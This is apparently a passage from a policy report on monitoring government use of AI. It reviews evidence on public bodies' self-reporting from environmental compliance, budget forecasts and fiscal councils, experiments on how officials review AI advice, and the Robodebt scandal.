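GAO's audits show what agencies left out of their AI inventories, but not whether an independent monitor would have left out less. Testing that would require a reliable count of delegation in many agencies that report on their own AI and in many similar agencies that outsiders monitor. No large dataset of this kind exists yet. The closest parallels are studies of how well public bodies obey environmental rules that another agency enforces, and of how accurately governments forecast their own budgets.

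### Public bodies under environmental law

For almost 40 years, Wilson and Rachal's claim that governments struggle to regulate public bodies rested mainly on case studies. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro turned it into a testable model. The managers of a power plant or water utility in this model obey a rule if violating it would leave them worse off. The regulator penalises a violation if tolerating it would leave the regulator worse off.

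| Cost | Public agency | Private firm |
|---|---|---|
| Complying | Equipment and staff, plus the political effort of raising taxes or charges | The same equipment and staff, but customers can more easily be made to pay |
| Violating | Lower risk of a penalty and a better chance of winning an appeal | Higher risk of a penalty, and possible loss of customers and investors |
| Tolerating a violation, for the regulator | Harm to the public | The same harm |
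| Penalising a violation, for the regulator | Higher, because appeals succeed more often and officials may sympathise with fellow public servants | Lower |

Konisky and Teodoro therefore predicted that public bodies would break the rules more often than private firms and that regulators would punish them less severely. In their model, the regulator knows about every violation, but with delegation to AI, a large part of the problem is detecting violations.

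They tested the predictions on two federal laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act, because public and private bodies covered by these laws often do the same work. The air data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 per cent of the plants and 18 per cent of the hospitals. The water data covered 4,277 utilities serving at least 10,000 people each, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 89 per cent of these utilities.

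Ownership isn't randomly assigned, so Konisky and Teodoro used regressions to separate its effect from other differences. They controlled for each facility's earlier violations, for local poverty, income, unemployment and racial composition, and for lasting differences between states and changes from year to year. The regressions for plants and hospitals also controlled for size and past inspections, and those for utilities controlled for size, age and water source.

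| Outcome | Public bodies compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any clean air rule in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority clean air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for breaking clean air rules | 1% less likely | No |
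| Fine for breaking clean air rules | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action against a water utility | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The gap was only about one percentage point for both kinds of clean air violation. When Konisky and Teodoro added all the other large facilities in the federal air records, public ownership no longer had a statistically significant effect, perhaps because the facilities were so varied. The only clear difference in enforcement was that regulators were less likely to fine a public plant or hospital. They were about as likely to take some action against it, which could be as mild as a warning. Fining public facilities less often may be sensible, since a fine on a public hospital takes money from the people it serves.

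### Tests that water utilities didn't carry out

Monitoring violations are the closest parallel to AI reporting. Water utilities must test their own water and publish the results. They commit a monitoring violation if they take too few samples, analyse them badly, report a problem late or fail to inform the public. Konisky and Teodoro consider these violations a better guide to the effect of ownership than health violations, because a utility controls whether it tests the water but not how clean its river is.

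The 29 per cent figure refers to the number of violations, not the chance of committing one. For a typical utility in Colorado in 2013, the model predicts 0.18 more monitoring violations a year under public ownership, which Konisky and Teodoro express as a share of the average for all utilities. The percentage is larger when a public utility is compared with an otherwise similar private one. The coefficient on public ownership is 0.55, which in this type of model multiplies the expected number of violations by e^0.55, or about 1.7. The model therefore predicts roughly 43 violations a year at 100 public utilities and 25 at 100 private ones.

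These utilities neglected measurement even though the law specified what to measure and a separate body, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or a state regulator, enforced it. Federal agencies have weaker instructions for AI, since they needn't report in their inventories how often officials overrule the software. They are therefore unlikely to measure human influence more diligently than utilities test water.

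However, the study compares public and private utilities that all had an outside regulator, so it can't show how many tests public utilities would have skipped if only their own town council had been checking. The results do suggest that a separate regulator isn't enough to make public bodies report as reliably as private ones.

The results also don't separate conflict of interest from incapacity. A manager may skip tests because the town won't pay for a technician or because a bad result would be embarrassing. One way to tell is to check whether utilities skip more tests when they have reason to expect bad water, but Konisky and Teodoro didn't do this. Konisky also warned, in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, against treating the findings simply as an argument for privatisation, which can reduce accountability. Public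 bodies might also comply more if they had stronger incentives and more help.

The violation records are also incomplete. The EPA depends on states to report violations, and GAO found in 2011 that states underreported them. Konisky and Teodoro assumed that the omissions were random. They argued that if the omissions weren't random, states were more likely to have left out violations by public utilities, which would make the true gap between public and private utilities wider than their estimate.

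### Optimism in official budget forecasts

Budget forecasts are a better place than missed water tests to look for self-interest in what governments report, because a wrong forecast can be too flattering or too harsh, while a missed test leaves no result to judge. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts with later outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, governments expected healthier budgets and faster growth than they got, and the errors were larger for forecasts that looked further ahead.

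| Forecast made | Budget balance too optimistic by | Annual growth too optimistic by |
|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 percentage points |
| Two years ahead | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 percentage points |
| Three years ahead | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 percentage points |

In an economy of $1 trillion, an error of 1.5 per cent of GDP means the budget is $15 billion worse than the government forecast. The American and British three-year forecasts were too optimistic by around 3 per cent of GDP. That is about the size of the two countries' average deficits, so both governments kept predicting that their deficits would disappear. But governments in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average, so optimism isn't inevitable when a government forecasts its own budget.

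Forecasts become less accurate further ahead, but honest ones should be too high about as often as too low. Frankel suggests that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. The bias was also larger when the economy was well above or below its long-run trend, as if officials expected booms to last and slumps to end quickly.

Frankel points out that a budget forecast may be a target rather than a product of wishful thinking. Officials may set it high because they know spending will creep up later. A finance ministry that does this is trying to improve the budget outcome, even though its forecasts look biased.

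Frankel also cites a comparison by the political scientists John Frendreis and Raymond Tatalovich, who found that OMB, the executive office that now runs the AI inventories, forecast growth, inflation and unemployment less accurately than the more independent Congressional Budget Office and Federal Reserve. OMB's errors didn't always favor the president. According to another study Frankel cites, it overestimated revenue from 1986 to 1993 and then underestimated it until 1999.

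### When governments must meet a target

Formal limits on deficits may make budget forecasts worse. Under the Stability and Growth Pact, euro countries are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. Frankel found that for each percentage point by which output exceeded its trend, these countries' two- and three-year budget forecasts were too optimistic by about another 0.5 per cent of GDP, and concluded that politicians met the target by adjusting their forecasts instead of their policies. The estimate probably overstates the pact's effect. The model has no separate term for booms in countries outside the pact, so some of the 0.5 may reflect the optimism that booms produce everywhere.

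Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, studied 27 EU countries and found that those with stronger budget rules made more optimistic forecasts of the primary balance (the budget balance before interest payments). Similarly, a ministry that must keep human review of AI above some minimum level may start to count every signature as a review.

Not all rules have this effect. *Institutional Quality and Official Budgetary Forecast Performance in EU Member States* (Cronin and McInerney, 2024) found that national frameworks for planning budgets several years ahead offset undue optimism. A government may therefore be able to improve its reports partly by changing its own procedures.

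The bias also looks less universal in more recent data. *Is the Road to Hell Paved with Good Intentions?* (Beetsma, Busse and colleagues, 2022) examined one-year budget forecasts by 27 EU governments from 1999 to 2019 and found an average error close to zero. Governments were slightly too optimistic in the first decade and slightly too pessimistic in the second. Greece's forecasts were too optimistic by 2 per cent of GDP on average, and Luxembourg's were too pessimistic by 1.75 per cent.

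This doesn't overturn Frankel's results, since Frankel also found little bias one year ahead and much more at three years. Cronin and McQuinn found in *Government debt forecast errors and the net expenditure rule in EU countries* that debt in 26 EU countries from 2012 to 2019 exceeded official forecasts by amounts that grew over a four-year horizon. But in *Are Official Forecasts of Output Growth in the EU Still Biased?* (2020), they found that official growth forecasts had become too pessimistic under the EU's tighter budget rules. A government can be cautious about one figure and optimistic about another in the same period, so a monitor that checked only one could easily misjudge the government.

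### Whether fiscal councils help

Many countries have responded to such problems by creating fiscal councils, which are independent, non-partisan bodies that scrutinise public finances. Some produce the official forecasts and others assess the government's. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) counted 39 councils in 2016 and 54 at the end of 2024 (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Fiscal Council Dataset*). These councils provide the best available test of whether independent monitors improve what governments report about themselves.

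Frankel's favourite example is Chile, which in 2000 introduced a budget rule that limits deficits unless the economy or the price of copper is below its long-run trend. Two panels of experts, not government officials, estimate those trends. Chile's one-year forecasts were too pessimistic on average, by 0.8 percentage points for growth and 1.4 per cent of GDP for the budget, and they didn't become more optimistic in booms. Frankel credits the panels, but the averages cover 1977 to 2009, and about two-thirds of those years came before the new system, so the forecasts may already have been cautious before the panels existed.

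The Chilean case also illustrates a problem with every study of councils. Prudent governments may be more willing to create a council, and would have forecast better than others even without one. Suppose country A's forecasts are too optimistic by 1.5 per cent of GDP before it creates a council and by 0.6 per cent afterwards. Over the same years, the error in country B, which has no council, falls from 1.0 to 0.7 per cent. A's error fell by 0.9 percentage points and B's by 0.3, so the estimated effect of the council is a reduction of 0.6 points.

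This method compares each country with its own past, so it doesn't matter if A was always more prudent than B. But if A appointed a more careful finance minister in the same year, the estimate of the council's effect would also include the minister's effect.

The 2018 study by Beetsma and colleagues used a regression version of this comparison. To deal with changes such as a new minister, they looked for an instrument, something that makes a country more likely to have a council but doesn't otherwise affect its forecasts. They considered several candidates, including the share of older people in the population and membership of the euro, but found none suitable. EU law also pushed many governments into creating councils they might not have chosen. The economists analysed these councils separately as a potentially cleaner test, but had too few cases to get reliable results.

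Their findings differ for bias and accuracy. A forecaster who is 2 points too high one year and 2 points too low the next has no bias but is inaccurate in both years.

| Forecast | Estimated effect of a council on optimism | Estimated effect on the size of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.34 percentage points less, not significant | No clear effect |
| Primary balance | 0.74% of GDP less, not significant | 1.1% of GDP smaller, significant only at the 10% level |

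A fall of 1.1 per cent of GDP would be large, about two-thirds of the average error, but the estimate is imprecise. The evidence that councils reduce optimism is even weaker. The study therefore gives more support for councils helping governments forecast competently than for councils removing a self-serving bias.

Beetsma and colleagues suggest that councils matter more for budget forecasts than for growth forecasts because banks and international bodies also forecast growth, which makes it harder for a government to stray far from the consensus. Fewer outsiders can forecast its budget, because the government has better information. If they are right, an independent monitor of AI could be especially useful, since agencies hold almost all the information about how officials use AI.

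The best evidence so far comes from *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026), which covers 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019. The paper estimates the effect of councils from differences in when countries created them. After a country created a council, its forecast errors for growth, revenue and spending fell, and the result held up under several other methods. Growth forecasts improved within two years, but revenue and spending forecasts took four or five. Metz and colleagues think governments changed their behaviour as sustained scrutiny put their reputations at risk.

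The method still assumes that countries with new councils would otherwise have followed the same trend as other countries. A government that overhauls its whole budget process when it creates a council would break that assumption. Even so, the larger sample and clearer results make it more likely that councils improve forecasts. If a monitor of AI took as long to produce its main benefits, a legislature that reviewed it after two years might abolish it before they appeared.

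### Which kinds of independence matter

An independent monitor may achieve little without access to data. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, compared deficit forecasts by 15 European governments with those of the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The international forecasts had some of the same problems as the governments' own. Merola and Pérez suggest that the two organisations' staff lacked inside information, tried to extract it from official forecasts, and picked up the political bias as well. A monitor of AI that relied on government agencies' inventories would face the same danger. Its figures could closely match the government's, and the public might take the agreement as confirmation.

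Publicity and a direct role in forecasting also seem to help. Beetsma and colleagues (2022) found that budgets turned out better relative to forecasts when a council with a high media profile produced or assessed the economic forecast. They would prefer councils to produce growth forecasts themselves, although few EU countries allow this. A council that only endorses the government's forecast will hesitate to reject a whole budget, so the government can be a little too optimistic. Similarly, a monitor that ran its own tests of human review would be harder to mislead than one that approved an agency's tests.

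Statistical studies have not yet shown which legal protections matter most. The 2018 study also examined legal independence, protected budgets and other safeguards separately, but did not identify any that mattered more than the others. The European Commission believes that independent fiscal institutions can improve budgeting if they have a strong institutional set-up and enough resources. That is plausible, and if it is true, a weak council's failure is little evidence of what a strong one could do.

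Politicians can also manipulate an independent body's work without interfering with its staff. Frankel describes how American politicians put expiry dates on tax cuts that they openly planned to extend. Because the Congressional Budget Office followed the law as written, it had to forecast a misleadingly small loss of revenue. An agency could similarly satisfy a monitor of AI with a written review procedure that its officials don't follow.

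### Forecasts have outcomes

The comparison with forecasts has a more basic limit. A year after forecasting its deficit, a government has to publish the actual figure, and anyone can compare the two. Even that figure needs checking. Greece at first grossly underestimated its 2009 deficit, and the EU's statistical office vets the numbers member states submit. But a deficit has an agreed definition, and a false figure is likely to be exposed eventually because somebody has to lend the government the money.

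Human influence has no agreed measure, and no later event will show that a ministry has overstated it. Councils may work partly because governments know that their errors will become visible. A monitor of AI would have to expose such errors itself.

Frankel's finding that bias grows with uncertainty suggests that self-reports about human influence could be more distorted than budget forecasts. They could also be less distorted, because ministers have less to gain from a flattering figure on overrides. Governments win or lose elections over taxes and spending, while few voters know how often caseworkers overrule software. The budget studies can't show which effect is larger.

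A legislature could make claims about human influence checkable by asking ministries to predict test results. Before an outside team ran a 500-file test like the one in the benefits example, the ministry would publish its estimate of how often staff working without the AI would disagree with the AI. One wrong prediction would prove little, but if many offices published estimates for several years and these were consistently too low, researchers could measure the bias much as Frankel did for budget forecasts.

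## Experiments and surveys on human review of AI in public offices

Governments usually respond to concerns about delegating decisions to AI by saying that an official reviews the output. If those officials reliably caught the software's mistakes, they would already be monitoring the AI, and an outside body would only have to collect their findings. Researchers can test how well people catch mistakes by giving them a mixture of good and bad advice and counting how often they follow the bad advice.

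### Early experiments with predictions

In 2023 the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published a set of Dutch experiments on automation bias and selective adherence, two ways that review can go wrong. Selective adherence means accepting advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, others that a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, so the experiment gave no evidence of automation bias.

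Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from software or a person, with no significant difference between the two. This effect did not appear when they repeated the experiment with civil servants, shortly after a scandal over discrimination in the Dutch childcare benefits system. The scandal may have made officials more careful, or just more aware of which answers would look bad.

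Comparing reviewers' deference to an algorithm and to a human expert shows only whether they defer more to the algorithm. A reviewer who approved everything would treat both alike, and so would show no automation bias by this measure.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or a fair one. They reported that participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases whether or not it was biased, so the participants' rejections did not filter out the discrimination. None of the participants were reviewing decisions for a government, although public offices also hire people.

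### Caseworkers with a chatbot

The experiment closest to the benefits office example used a chatbot. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. They help people apply for food stamps, while government staff decide the applications. The researchers asked each caseworker to answer 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules without looking anything up. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, and the other 94 also saw a suggested answer to each one. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 per cent.

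| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Caseworkers did better with a chatbot than without one, but they reviewed its answers poorly. Those whose chatbot was right 80 to 93 per cent of the time would have scored higher by copying every answer, because they replaced more right answers than wrong ones.

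Gosciak and colleagues looked separately at 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion from the chatbot. The control group answered 38 per cent of these correctly. A correct suggestion raised accuracy to 73 per cent, while a wrong one lowered it by 18 percentage points, to about 20 per cent.

Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, which about three-quarters of the control group answered correctly. A correct suggestion raised that share by about 10 points, to 85 per cent, while a wrong one cut it by about 50 points. A chatbot must therefore be right on roughly five easy questions in six before it does more good than harm. Across all 35 questions, it needs to be right on only a little more than a third. The figure for easy questions is rough because there were only four of them.

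The caseworkers were also very poor at judging how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its actual accuracy and their estimate was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70 per cent of its suggestions, and the rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. If officials behave the same way, ministries with excellent systems and ministries with terrible ones could report similar override rates.

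Government specialists with the rules in front of them might do better than the nonprofit caseworkers, who cover a dozen or more programmes. The questions were also based on mistakes that trained government staff make. Wrong answers had no effect on real applicants, and 37 per cent of the caseworkers failed a demanding attention check. A short test also can't show how people treat a tool once they know it well. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation of a caseworker chatbot that included a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, found that use tended to decline.

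*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a field experiment in which public sector staff with generative AI produced work of 17 per cent higher quality and worked 34 per cent faster than a control group. These figures are weak evidence that staff reviewed the AI's output well, because they don't measure how many of its errors staff noticed.

### Green's case against relying on review

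*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, court rulings and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input. Green argued that none of these approaches offers reliable protection. An office can get round the restriction on solely automated decisions by having an official sign off on them. Discretion helps only if officials use it well, and most of the evidence Green reviewed suggested that people override algorithms in the wrong cases. The documents that demand meaningful input don't define it precisely.

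Green also thinks such rules can do harm, because the promise of review lets a government adopt a tool it would otherwise have to fix or abandon. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but told critics it was only a second opinion. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score as long as it didn't determine the sentence, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green pointed out that this is contradictory, because a score is useful only if it changes some decisions, and that is the influence that worried the court.

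Human review can also shift blame onto the officials who use the system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man based on a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, since they chose to use a poorly tested system. Officials who expect to be blamed for missing an error also have good reason not to report it.

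The caseworker experiment supports Green's view that people are bad at judging algorithmic advice, but a field trial in child protection suggests otherwise. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect in one American county, where teams of about five social workers had to decide quickly which families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. They consulted it in at least 73 per cent of those decisions but were free to ignore it.

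Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children in the group with the score, even though the teams investigated no more families overall. Grimon and Mills also estimated that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. That estimate is less certain than the difference in admissions, because letting the algorithm decide real cases by itself was legally and practically impossible.

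The social workers had several advantages over an official who reviews AI drafts. They knew about the current allegation, while the score drew only on past records. They also discussed each case as a group, and they received a number rather than a finished argument to approve. Their notes suggest that the score let them pay more attention to recent changes in the family. Human review can therefore work when reviewers have information the software lacks and enough time to use it. Hospital records also mattered, because they let Grimon and Mills measure success from records that the child protection agency did not write.

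Research on judges is also mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a trial of a risk tool in which judges followed its recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and other research in which judges often overrode AI. Some judges outperformed the algorithm, so an average across reviewers can hide some who improve decisions a great deal and others who make them worse.

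None of these studies tests whether oversight rules lead governments to adopt worse tools, which would require comparing the tools that agencies bought with and without such a rule. The American principal-basis test at least gives agencies the opportunity Green describes, since they can avoid the safeguards for high-impact AI by promising independent review. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that their form of review works, and to get public approval before they use the algorithm.

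### Judgement, time and incentive

Reviewers may miss an error because they can't recognise it, because they lack the time to look, or because they gain nothing by objecting. Training helps only with the first problem, and hiring more reviewers helps mainly with the second.

Many of the Los Angeles caseworkers seem to have lacked the knowledge to check the chatbot's suggestions. They took about 37 seconds per question with the chatbot and 38 without, so the suggestions did not make them rush. Years of experience made little difference to their scores. In real offices, there is the added problem that nobody may know the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the EU's rules on human oversight, points out that this makes it hard to show that AI has unduly influenced a reviewer. Green notes that governments also tend to buy software because it outperforms their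 staff at some task, and then ask the same staff to check it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took a little extra work, or when they thought well of AI. HUD's reviewers also faced extra work when they wanted to keep a rule. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research that time pressure may make people rely on AI even more, so the federal staff cuts could weaken even the reviews that continue.

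Evidence on incentives comes mainly from comparing different kinds of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, and where such experts showed the bias, it was much weaker. Several of the other studies paid online workers to predict, for example, whether a criminal would reoffend. Those workers had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. The difference could also come from the experts' greater knowledge. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites separate evidence that having to answer to others reduces automation bias.

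Civil servants have more at stake than online workers, but this does not always encourage them to object. A caseworker who catches an error protects a claimant, but may miss a daily target or annoy a manager who has promised that the software works. No participant in the caseworker or recruitment experiments is known to have had such a manager, so the results are little evidence of how a conflict of interest at the top of an office affects the people who review its drafts.

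An office could learn which problem it has by planting errors. Suppose it mixes 100 faulty drafts into a month's ordinary work and its officials catch 20. The next month, it gives a random group of officials twice as long for each file and another group formal credit for every error they catch. If the first group catches 60, lack of time was a large part of the problem. If the second group catches 60, the officials could already spot the errors but had too little reason to object. If neither group improves, the office should try both changes together before concluding that its staff can't judge the drafts.

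The office would have to correct every planted draft before it reached a claimant. Even so, this kind of test would be more realistic than most existing research, which *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes for relying heavily on artificial checking tasks.

### How public sector workers use AI

In experiments, everyone also knows that AI produced the advice, which offices can't take for granted. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in March 2025. Many more of them used generative AI than thought their organisation had adopted AI.

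| Region | Have used generative AI at work | Say their organisation has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 84% | Just over 50% |
| United States | 70% | 32% |
| Seven EU countries | 65% | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 55% | 36% |

Most of this use was administrative. More than 70 per cent of users wrote emails with it, and over half used it to read, review or edit documents. Work directly with the public was the least common use. A benefits office could still delegate a good deal to AI without buying anything, if its caseworkers pasted applications into a free chatbot. An inventory that agencies compile from contracts and official projects would miss this use.

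Managers may know about the chatbots and tolerate them, so the gap between personal and official use doesn't measure concealment. Supervisors were heavier users than other staff, at 77 per cent against 62. Esnaashari and colleagues don't report asking workers whether they told their managers or noted the AI's role in a file. Some Australian agencies have banned freely available chatbots and allow only authorised tools, according to BusinessThink's *GenAI opportunities and risks for the Australian public service*. Staff who break such a ban have a reason to hide it, so a strict rule could make an agency's records less accurate.

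Older American surveys show an even wider gap. The Roosevelt Institute contrasts an October 2023 survey in which mayors reported that 2 per cent of cities used AI with a September 2024 survey in which more than half of senior government workers used it regularly. The two are hard to compare because they were taken almost a year apart and the first measured use by cities, while the second measured use by individual workers.

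Esnaashari and colleagues recruited volunteers from the online panel Prolific and did not weight the answers to match each country's workforce. People who take online surveys may be unusually comfortable with AI. Only about 180 of the 950 American respondents (19 per cent) worked for the federal government, so the results are a poor guide to the agencies that compile the AI inventories. A monitor would learn more by asking officials anonymously whether AI drafted the last decision they signed, what they changed and whether the file records the use of AI.

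### When citizens feel they lose control

Officials are only some of the people whose influence is at stake. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how descriptions of government AI affect citizens' sense of control. They started from principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when someone hands a task to an agent they can't fully observe. They identified three tensions in handing government work to AI:

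- Assessability: people may be unable to understand how the system reaches decisions.
- Dependency: a government that loses its human expertise may be unable to take the work back.
- Contestability: people may have no effective way to challenge a decision.

The experiment covered 1,198 people in Britain, recruited to resemble the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each read three short descriptions of government work, on tax, welfare and bail, in random order. The researchers randomly chose one of five versions of each description. One version described officials doing the work, and another described AI doing it with clear benefits. The other three described the same benefits but added a paragraph about one of the tensions. Participants then rated statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government".

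| Description | Felt loss of control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and an assessability problem | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits and a dependency problem | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits and a contestability problem | 5.36 |

Hearing only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also made people feel slightly less in control. When participants also heard about any of the three problems, trust fell below its level in the version with human officials, and roughly two-thirds wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", because early gains in efficiency may win support for systems whose drawbacks people notice only later.

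The results also give a government a motive to report selectively. It gains trust by advertising faster services, but loses more than it gained if it admits that nobody can properly challenge the software. The experiment can't show whether ministers act on this motive, or whether people would react more angrily if they discovered the problem themselves.

No version described human officials whose decisions were opaque or impossible to appeal, so some of the rise may have come from reading bad news about the state rather than from the use of AI. Participants also answered minutes after reading a hypothetical description, and their views might fade or harden over months of dealing with a real office.

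People can also have more or less control than they feel they have. A claimant may feel powerless before an AI system even though its decisions are easier to appeal than those of the official it replaced. Another may feel no loss of control because the refusal letter doesn't mention that software wrote it.

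## Case reports: who discovered failures of automated administration

Investigators have reconstructed in detail who noticed the failures in a few government scandals, including Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the cancellation of humanities grants in the United States. Experiments on how people review a machine's advice can't show this. Robodebt used simple arithmetic and the Dutch tax office used an older kind of risk model, so neither involved today's AI. In the humanities case, officials used ChatGPT.

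### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, compared the income people declared each fortnight with the totals their employers reported to the tax office. It had made this comparison for years, but before Robodebt a mismatch was only a reason for a compliance officer to review the file, and officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. This figure comes from the overview by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces.

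Under Robodebt, software generated a letter telling the recipient to explain the mismatch online. If the recipient didn't reply, or confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. It treated the average as the person's real income in each fortnight. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 of these letters a week.

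Suppose someone is out of work and claims benefits for the first half of the year, then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight. The employer reports $26,000 for the year. The benefit, at rates invented for this example, is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

| Each fortnight in the first half of the year | Actual | Assumed by the software |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
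| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |

The software calculates an overpayment of $5,850 over 13 fortnights, and the department adds a 10 per cent penalty, although the person declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

Australian law bases benefits on what people actually earn each fortnight, so that help arrives when they need it. The online scheme could use an average instead. Recipients could correct the average with old payslips, but the scheme reached back about five years, and the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the scheme, had debts based on averaging.

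### Who knew about Robodebt first

In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, were the first to warn, in late 2014, that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 repeated that the law would have to change. But the proposal that went to the cabinet a few weeks later said no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a manager at Human Services had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the two departments prepared the proposal.

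The public found out within three months of the scheme's full launch. By December 2016, newspapers and social media were full of stories of people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first learned of the debts from debt collectors. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, had already taken complaints to ministers and to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The government still kept averaging incomes until November 2019. Outsiders could prove that individual debts were wrong, but they didn't have the legal advice against the whole method.

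### The Ombudsman's 2017 inquiry

Few real cases come closer to testing an independent monitor than the Commonwealth Ombudsman's inquiry into Robodebt. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies, doesn't answer to the departments it investigates and can compel them to produce documents. It opened the inquiry on its own initiative in January 2017 and asked, among other things, whether the scheme followed the law.

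According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the royal commission found that officials from Social Services did not mention the 2014 advice when they met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January. The department then asked one of the lawyers who had written that advice for another opinion. The lawyer wrote that the government could use averaging as a last resort, and the commission concluded that the lawyer had done so under pressure. When the Ombudsman's office asked for the department's legal advice in February, Social Services sent only the new opinion.

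The omission came to light because Human Services had separately handed over the 2015 ministerial briefing, which said the law would have to change. When the Ombudsman's office asked again, Social Services produced the 2014 advice and wrote that Human Services had since adjusted the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. That was false because the adjustment, a chance for people to correct the figures, had been part of the plan from the beginning.

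The acting head of Human Services had asked for legal advice on averaging in early January. According to the royal commission, the permanent head stopped that work out of concern that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful.

The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticised many practical faults in the robodebt scheme but found that its rules accurately reflected the law. In an appendix to the report, the head of Social Services vouched for the scheme's legality. Ministers cited the report for the next two years against journalists, opposition politicians and a critical Senate committee. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the royal commission's view that the report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy".

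Deception only partly explains this. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, told the commission that his team had doubted the department's legal advice but couldn't reach a firm contrary view, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). The draft report's questions about legality were left out of the final version. Glenn accepted that he should have stated plainly that the report didn't deal with legality, and should have referred the question to a tribunal. Louise Macleod, a former senior colleague, said that if the office had had the 2014 documents, it would have publicly called for the government to scrap the scheme.

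The royal commission thought the Ombudsman's office had enough information to investigate further. The office held two contradictory legal opinions and an explanation that made little sense. It could have used its powers to compel answers or obtained its own legal advice. Instead, officials at Human Services came to think they could negotiate the report's wording, and nobody at the Ombudsman's office corrected them.

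Something similar happened in 2019, when a new Ombudsman drafted a follow-up report with a section on legality. The head of Human Services told him the legal position was "not uncertain" and argued that commenting on it might influence a court case, so the Ombudsman removed the section. Two weeks later, before the report was public, government lawyers advised the department that it would probably lose the case, but the department didn't tell the Ombudsman.

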